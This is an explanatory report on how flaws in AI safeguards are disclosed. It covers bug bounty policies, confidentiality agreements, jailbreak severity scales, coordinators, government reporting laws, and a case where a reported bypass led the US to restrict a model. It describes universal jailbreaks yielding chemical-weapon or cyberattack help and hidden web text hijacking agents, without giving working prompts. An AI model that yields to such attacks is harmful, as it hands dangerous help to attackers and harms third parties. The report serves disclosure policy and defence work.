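The last label is a little misleading, because only seven of the 103 companies explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind, and many may be young companies that haven't set one up yet. Some companies fix AI vulnerabilities even though their policies don't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had fixed some. A company can also encourage AI reports in general while excluding the most dangerous ones, as Google does with jailbreaks.

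Companies' reporting policies also don't match the problems that reach the public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving companies in the sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy incidents. Even so, someone who finds a biased hiring tool will usually have trouble finding a company that accepts reports about it.

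The survey is somewhat dated, since its latest policy changes are from August 2025. It also can't show what companies do with reports. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% include some commitment about response times, compared with 31% of the others, but nobody checked whether the companies kept those commitments.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Eight of the companies said they excluded AI flaws because they wanted more evidence of real harm, seven said the behaviour was normal for a model, and five said finders couldn't reproduce it reliably. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

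The company's definition of a security problem makes sense for ordinary software, where a bug bounty mostly protects customers from attackers who might, for example, read their email. Someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards hasn't attacked any other customer. But if the chatbot then helps them plan an attack, the victims may be people who have never used it, and the definition doesn't cover harm to them.

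OpenAI has widened its definition since the survey. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as hidden text that makes an AI agent leak its user's information (OpenAI, 2026). The finder has to show that the attack works at least half the time. The bounty still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them.

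The 50% rule makes reports much easier to check. If a hijack works half the time, ten attempts will almost certainly include a success, but if it works 2% of the time, ten attempts will probably all fail. The rule also leaves out flaws that would be very useful to an attacker. Suppose hidden text on a popular web page hijacks 20% of the assistants that read it. After 1,000 visits the attacker has about 200 victims, but the flaw is well below the threshold. OpenAI may still reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

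Google's other reason is that it thinks jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, and FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 give them some support. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI also drew up a minimum standard made up entirely of defences other developers already use. If those defences work as well for Google, it could improve its safeguards without waiting for new research.

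Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this evidence isn't independent of the argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. But Google's argument is weak even if repairs are slow. Slow repairs are a reason to give the developer more time before anyone publishes, but the developer still needs to find out about the flaw.

### Twelve places to send a report

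A finder who wants to report a flaw in several models has to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Nine allow public disclosure and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. Only three let the finder stay anonymous: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database.

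Reporting forms have from seven fields, for OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OpenAI requires four fields, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA requires up to 20. A longer form isn't necessarily more useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it and where the finder was. But most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open question.

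Companies also sort reports in ways that outsiders can't easily predict. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its bounty program, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. OpenAI had more than one route for reporting the same kind of problem. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC.

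The count of nine systems that allow publication makes the field look more open than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let people publish ordinary vulnerabilities but run separate programmes that forbid them to discuss jailbreaks.

### What happens at the largest developers

In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, meaning one prompt that got the model to answer five questions about dangerous biology. Entrants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. People can now apply at any time, which meets one of the demands that Barton-Cooper and Gleave made the following month, but entrants still have to sign the agreement.

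Anthropic has a similar bounty covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its channel for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 works quite differently. The table draws mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, weapons | Anthropic, cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $50,000 | Yes | No |
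| Publication | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Allowed once Anthropic and the finder agree on timing |
| Telling other affected developers | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because it was under pressure after the US government restricted Fable 5. The timing makes that plausible, but Anthropic had reasons to treat cyber and biological jailbreaks differently even without the pressure. Security researchers expect to be able to publish, and describing a cyber jailbreak may be less dangerous than describing a jailbreak that leads to a biological weapon.

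People who aren't accepted onto a bounty program have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these people have nowhere safe to go, which is a slight exaggeration, because in 2024 Anthropic invited reports of any safety problem by email. But an email address is a poor substitute for a proper reporting channel. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. The message included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

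Google offers a "thumbs-down" button and a form for reporting illegal content. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button, they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. Neither option has room to explain how a jailbreak works, so someone who had found a serious one could report the bad answer but not the flaw that produced it. Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme.

Companies may have a legal motive for ignoring reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. It is hard to tell whether this affects how companies treat reports, because an understaffed safety team would also leave emails unanswered. Ignoring a report also wouldn't remove the evidence, because the finder would still have a copy. A jury might think worse of a company that received a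 warning about chemical weapons and did nothing.

### When an embargo never ends

Under the bounties for flaws related to biological weapons, the finder must keep a flaw secret until the developer agrees to its release, and the developer may never agree. The finder therefore can't pressure a slow developer by threatening to publish. Even after the developer fixes the flaw, the finder can't tell anyone how serious it was or how long it stayed open.

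The agreements could also keep a transferable flaw dangerous for longer. In the earlier example with five developers, publishing the flaw did more good than harm only once four of them had completely fixed it. If a finder reports the flaw to one developer and the agreement bars the finder from telling the other four, the first developer can repair its model, but the others won't know they need to. With only one model fixed, publication would still do more harm than good.

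The first developer could warn the others itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders can't tell how much they share, and a developer that isn't a member may hear nothing.

Developers have a good case for keeping some of the material secret indefinitely. A model's explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is still dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced it. A blocked prompt may also work on a later model or on another company's. OpenAI has an extra reason to keep its test questions secret, because entrants who knew them in advance could prepare for those questions instead of finding a universal jailbreak.

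These reasons justify keeping prompts, answers and test questions secret, but not the existence of a jailbreak or how long it took to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. These terms would end most of the secrecy without losing much of the protection it provides.

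Anthropic accepts time limits of 30 and 45 days for flaws in someone else's product, but the policy that sets them doesn't generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a software patch usually removes a flaw more completely than a new filter does, but the gap between a month for other companies and no limit for Anthropic is still large.

Strict agreements may also drive away the people developers most need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote someone who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was too much to ask. They also say many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X. If so, an agreement meant to keep dangerous material private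 could make more of it public. Nobody appears to have counted how many people post instead of signing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now have much better access and more freedom to publish than bounty hunters. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

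OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

How much freedom these terms give depends on how the companies apply them. "Confidential information" could mean a working jailbreak, which OpenAI should be able to remove, or an embarrassingly long repair time. Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions sounds stricter, but "narrow" is also open to dispute. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay seems less worrying, since Transluce's own policy already allows for one.

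Both arrangements are far more open than the biology bounties. An evaluator working inside the company can publish with some parts removed, while an outsider who finds a jailbreak through a biology bounty needs permission to publish anything. But the companies choose whom to let in, so they may exclude someone who would have found a flaw they missed.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

Developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, despite the conflict of interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often use unpublished criteria, so one company may treat a report as an emergency while another hardly reacts. Although FAR.AI knows many of the people at these companies, Gleave says the companies still dispute its severity ratings and set the repair timetable themselves.

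In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies were helping to develop it. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
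4. How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak gets a 0 whatever the other answers are. Otherwise, a grader can set the level above the total, for example because there is no fix in sight, but not below it.

The fourth question makes a jailbreak's severity depend partly on who knows about it. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets zero. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but someone who reports a jailbreak quietly may get a lower grade than someone who posts the same one online. If the developer uses the grade to prioritize repairs, the careful finder may wait longer for a fix. The score can also become outdated without anyone noticing,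 because an attacker who finds the same jailbreak won't tell the developer.

A bigger problem with the first question is that each company can point to the others' models to justify a low grade. If attackers can get the same malicious program out of five companies' models, each company can argue that its own jailbreak adds very little, since the attackers could use the other four. All five could then give their jailbreaks a low grade even though attackers can still get the program. Anthropic made a similar argument about the jailbreak behind the restriction of Fable 5, after finding that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

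The argument is sound for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it wouldn't stop the attackers, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether the whole industry has a problem. Anthropic's example uses Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find it before any other tool could would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. That score is right for Log4Shell, which has had a patch for years. But when five models share an unrepaired weakness, the other models attackers could use are part of the problem.

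Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, 0DIN, gives a jailbreak a higher score if it affects more companies and models, whereas Anthropic's four questions don't count how many companies it affects. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of a jailbreak's score out of 10 depends on how many companies and models it affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for, and 30% on how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that gets full marks for subjects and danger but almost none for reach would therefore score about 6. Finders can use the formula to estimate their score before they report, although they can still disagree about how dangerous an answer is.

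The industry may settle on a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one modelled on CVSS, the severity score for software vulnerabilities. It is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much like Anthropic's first three questions. A common scale would make it easier to notice when a company gives unusually low grades. But the Forum's members are AI developers, and a company could still grade its own failures leniently. Preventing this would require an outside grader, such as the proposed clearinghouse, or at least someone to hear appeals.

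### How long do repairs take?

There are no good figures on how long AI developers take to repair safeguards, because nobody has published a record of when each flaw was reported and when the fix came out. Google's Project Zero kept such a record for the software flaws it reported, so it could work out average repair times.

The scattered cases don't show how developers typically respond. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, but the problems were software vulnerabilities, not flaws in the model's behaviour. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier group of researchers who told several companies that invisible characters could mislead their language systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies hadn't fixed the problem at the time.

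When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked without any changes. Publicity usually seems to make software companies patch flaws sooner, but in this case it did not lead to a fix before the new model's release. DeepSeek may not have known about the flaw, may have tried and failed to fix it, or may not have considered it important. Publicity puts pressure on a developer only if the developer expects customers or regulators to care.

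The confidentiality agreements make it harder to get better figures on repair times, because finders know when they reported a jailbreak but can't publish the dates. Developers could publish summary figures themselves. If a company announced that it had received reports of 12 universal jailbreaks in a year and fixed half of them within nine days, an attacker would learn almost nothing useful. Customers could see from yearly figures whether the company was getting faster, and finders would have a better idea of how long to wait.

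## Who should learn of a flaw before the public does?

People who can fix a flaw or protect others from it should hear about it first. But many of them could also do damage. A rival developer can repair its own model, but it can also tell customers that the first developer's model is unsafe. A government can warn hospitals, but its spies may want to use the flaw. In June 2026, after hearing about a single safeguard bypass, the US government restricted an AI model so severely that its developer withdrew it worldwide.

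Even well-intentioned recipients may leak a flaw. Suppose each has a 2% chance of doing so during an embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. The recipients' care matters as much as their number. If each had a 0.5% chance, it would take 40 recipients to reach the same 18%.

An eleventh recipient adds 1.6 percentage points to the risk. In the earlier worked example, publishing a flaw before there was a fix did 200 units of net harm, so the extra risk adds about 3.3 units of harm on average. Attackers in that example also did half a unit of harm to each unprotected deployer. A hosting company that would have the fix ready on the day of publication is therefore worth telling if it serves at least seven of the 1,000 deployers, but someone who can't fix anything or protect anyone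 is not.

It also helps to tell some recipients later. Suppose the embargo lasts 60 days and each recipient's 2% risk builds up evenly. If ten recipients hear at the start and the other forty hear only six days before publication, the chance of a leak falls from 64% to about 25%. That is a good argument for OpenAI's staged process, although the risk may not build up evenly. The PHP leak, for example, came two days before the planned release, when many companies were preparing for it.

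These sums cover only leaks that somebody notices. A recipient who secretly exploits the flaw may do more harm, because the others will keep believing the embargo is working.

### Rival developers

Developers have a strong reason to warn each other about transferable flaws, since an attacker who can no longer use one model can switch to another. But the developer that gives the warning gains little from it. It reveals a weakness in its own product, uses staff time to help a competitor, and may lose the chance to advertise that its model resists an attack that works on everyone else's.

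Suppose six developers each find one transferable flaw a year. By warning the others, the finder loses 15 units and each of the other five gains 10. If everyone shares, each developer loses 15 units and gains 50, so they all do better with an agreement to share than without one. But a developer that receives warnings and never shares keeps the full 50, so each does better still by breaking the agreement while the others keep sharing.

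The main agreement of this kind is between members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The forum's executive director told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All the members at the time signed the agreement in March 2025, and the sharing is voluntary, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as safeguard bypasses, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

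Members do seem to use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but that description doesn't show how much they shared. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking the Forum to publish how much its members used the channel.

The best-documented use of the Forum is detecting copying, which has little to do with bypasses. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models by training on their answers. That shows the Forum works when members face a common rival. It is weaker evidence that members will share their own failures, because a company isn't embarrassed to report being copied.

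Competition law may also make AI companies cautious about sharing flaws with each other. If competitors meet to discuss which requests their products should refuse, regulators could suspect them of agreeing on more than safety. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. The request is reasonable, but it also suits the Forum's members. Legal protection wouldn't give a company a reason to help its rivals.

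The agreement also leaves out developers whose models may have the same flaws, including SpaceXAI, Mistral and all the Chinese companies. Members might be willing to warn SpaceXAI, but warning DeepSeek is harder, partly because members suspect Chinese companies of copying their models and partly because Chinese law may require DeepSeek to pass the warning to its government.

### Coordinators

A coordinator such as CERT/CC doesn't sell a competing model, so it can warn every developer without gaining a commercial advantage. People who find flaws often need a coordinator's help. Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers came to them several times with flaws that affected more than one developer, mainly to ask where to report them.

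CERT/CC's AI cases began with problems close to ordinary software bugs. In September 2023 it started coordinating a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which Trail of Bits had found in graphics chips. The flaw let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. CERT/CC contacted seven chip designers, some of whose products proved safe, and everyone published in January 2024. That took about four months, longer than the usual 90 days, but the case suited CERT/CC's methods well because each company could test its own chips and tell clearly whether a fix stopped the leak.

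In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two safeguard bypasses that worked on chatbots from several companies. The bypasses resembled the transferable flaws that worry AI researchers. CERT/CC collected statements from the companies and reported that some had changed their services to stop the bypasses. It rated each bypass low in severity on its own but warned that a more serious attacker could use them to get dangerous help.

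The second case shows that a coordinator can notify companies of a flaw in how models behave and publish their replies, but not that the repairs lasted. CERT/CC can't inspect a hosted model, and nobody seems to have published tests of how often the two bypasses worked a few months later. A handful of public notes also can't show how CERT/CC would cope with hundreds of such reports a year. It may soon find out, because FLARE-AI can now send reports straight to it, and two of FLARE-AI's authors work at CERT.

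CERT/CC's neutrality is also limited, because it belongs to a research centre that the US Defense Department sponsors. That has rarely stopped foreign software companies from working with it, but a Chinese developer might hesitate to explain an unfixed weakness in its best model to an American military contractor.

### What companies must tell governments

Governments can be useful recipients. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave British and American government testers access to tools and safeguard details that the public can't see. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the testers examined several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and their findings helped the company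 improve the filters. In that arrangement the government finds flaws itself, and the developer decides what to share.

Some laws take that decision away from the developer. They differ most in what triggers a report.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are using a vulnerability in a product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, 14 days after a fix for a final report | National security response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
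| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | The company learns of a vulnerability in its product | Two days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving an advanced AI model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar safety incident | 72 hours | A state office |

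The EU duty began on 11 September 2026, and *Policy Pulse* called it the largest expansion of mandatory disclosure intake in years. It applies to products with digital parts, from doorbells to operating systems. It may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it could cover a program that contains a model.

A European manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw until somebody is attacking it, whereas a Chinese one has to report every flaw it learns of. VulnCheck's figures suggest that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities. If that rate held for a company with 1,000 newly discovered flaws, it would report about 14 under the EU rule and all 1,000 under the Chinese one. Most of the other 986 would still be secret, so they would be more useful to a spy than the 14, which other attackers already have and defenders may be watching for.

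The two American laws are about harm more than flaws. California's definition covers events such as a catastrophe that a model helped cause, or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. A developer that receives a report of a universal bypass but has no sign that anyone has used it would probably not have to tell either state. Governments will therefore learn of few flaws they could exploit through these laws, but they will also get little early warning.

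### Will a state use what it is told?

China's rules have caused the most concern. They also forbid finders to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. When an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell in 2021, the company told the American foundation that maintained the software, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't also told the ministry promptly.

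In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the ministry sends the reports it receives and found that one recipient was a body with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rules might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. This evidence does not link any particular company's report to an attack. But an agency that hacks foreign computers can now see reports of unfixed flaws, and it would be surprising if it never used one of those flaws.

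European critics feared something similar. While the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched vulnerabilities, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. The final law lets the first national team to receive a report delay passing it on in some circumstances. The leak example suggests that reducing the number of recipients in this way is worthwhile, but the first team still knows about the flaw.

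The US government has a formal procedure for flaws it wants to keep secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in 2017, a few months after the WannaCry attack used an exploit leaked from the National Security Agency. An agency that learns of a vulnerability that isn't public submits it to an interagency board. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for spying or police work. It then decides whether to tell the vendor, and it later reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

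The board in effect weighs the same considerations as a finder, plus what the government gains from silence. That gain is hard to check from outside. The government has said that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. Without knowing how many it kept secret, outsiders can't tell whether 39 was most of them or a small fraction. The rules also make exceptions, for instance where an agency has promised a partner to keep a flaw confidential.

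It is unclear how far the process covers flaws in AI models. An American agency may be less tempted by a safeguard bypass than critics fear, because if it wants unrestricted help from an American model, it can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. It would have much more use for a flaw that let it hijack an AI assistant that foreign officials rely on, so finders should be more careful about giving a government that kind of flaw.

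In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed telling the US government about more than flaws. Developers and outside testers would warn it when a model gained a dangerous ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities better than most experts. A government coordinator would pass the warning to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare, ideally before the model was released. There is nothing in the model to patch, because the ability may be exactly what customers want, but the warning gives defenders time to fix their own systems.

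Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company first gave it to 12 partners in consultation with US security agencies, then to about 40 more American companies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, which officials approved, and then told officials it had added about 50 more. Each addition let another organisation repair its software, but the growing list damaged officials' trust. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a foreign telecommunications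 firm when the government asked.

### How one bypass took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but had much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic.

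Herrera and Nolan report that on 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models were also worrying. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a different account from *Politico*, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Either way, officials knew about the bypass within two days of the model's release.

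The next day they told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the company said it got 90 minutes and no earlier warning. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

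The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's reasons came out mainly through a presidential adviser's posts and unnamed officials:

- David Sacks, the adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a bypass and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it. Officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of argument.
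- One official told Axios that Mythos was more capable than any other model on the market, so a bypass of its safeguards was more dangerous.
- The government suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a source in Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their talks about the bypass.

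Sacks's account and Anthropic's are easier to reconcile than they seem. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and officials could reasonably have taken this as a refusal to fix it. But Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build, test and agree on the repair, so in practice it could meet an order to fix the model within 90 minutes only by withdrawing it.

Officials had a better case than some of their critics acknowledged. They had a report from a credible company about a model built on a system that its own developer considered too dangerous for general release. They couldn't know that evening whether more work on the same bypass would produce something much worse. If it had, each day of delay could have been harmful.

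Anthropic's later findings count against the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same code, including a small, cheap model of its own and an open-weight one from China. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran this test itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the test.

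### The objections

Within three days, security professionals had published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) gave an early count of more than 30 signatories, and Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) reported roughly 100. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, led the group, and Katie Moussouris also signed.

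The signatories argued that the order had taken the best tools away from people who repair software while attackers kept everything they already had. Withdrawing a model stops the bypass but, unlike a patch, also ends the model's legitimate uses. Many of the signatories weren't neutral, because they work for companies that sell security services and wanted to use Fable 5. Their argument also depends on Anthropic being right that attackers gained little from the bypass. If Fable 5 had been giving criminals help they couldn't get elsewhere, defenders might have been better off without the model for a few weeks.

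The letter's requests are easier to defend, because they don't depend on how dangerous this bypass was. The signatories wanted the government to consult industry and academics, make rules through a democratic process, give companies enough time to fix a problem, and restrict models no more than safety requires. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a clear and fair procedure.

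Some people who favour export controls on AI also objected. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) that the order stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British staff from working on the models. That restriction makes more sense if officials were mostly worried about foreign access to Mythos than if they were trying to contain a bypass, which American criminals could have used just as easily.

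Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

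The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Its new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Government testers examined the filter, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that Anthropic quoted them as calling its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant bypasses, let officials test the repairs, and give them earlier access to its most capable models.

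### What finders and developers can learn from it

Amazon told the developer first, in line with coordinated disclosure. But it told the government at most about two days later, before the developer had fixed the flaw. Project Zero gives vendors seven days even for flaws that attackers are already using. A finder who tells a government can't take the information back or control whether officials respond with advice, a test or an order. For a narrow bypass that nobody is known to be using, it makes sense to give the developer at least a few days with the report before telling the government. If a bypass gives real help with a biological weapon, the finder should tell the government immediately, because it can do things that the developer can't, such as warning laboratories or looking for the people who used the bypass.

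Companies could also use this route against competitors. Amazon sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's. There is no evidence that it wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, and its investment in Anthropic gave it a strong reason not to, but a rival with no such investment would lose nothing from a withdrawal. Every leading model probably has some narrow bypass, so a government that acts on one report without testing other models will punish whichever developer it hears about first. A shared severity scale would help officials compare reports, but they would still have to do the comparison.

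Developers may conclude that telling the government less is safer, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned within days of the order. Suppose a developer finds ten significant bypasses a year and thinks each report to the government has a 5% chance of leading to a shutdown. If it reported all ten, it would expect about a 40% chance of at least one shutdown a year. It could lower that risk by reporting fewer bypasses, or by not looking very hard for them.

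So far Anthropic has promised to share more, but it did so while trying to get the restrictions on its models lifted. Other developers also have reason to pay attention, because the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A government could likewise promise not to restrict an AI model over a bypass that its developer has reported and is fixing on an agreed timetable, unless people are in immediate danger. Officials would give up some freedom to act quickly, but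 they would probably hear about more bypasses while there was still time to fix them.
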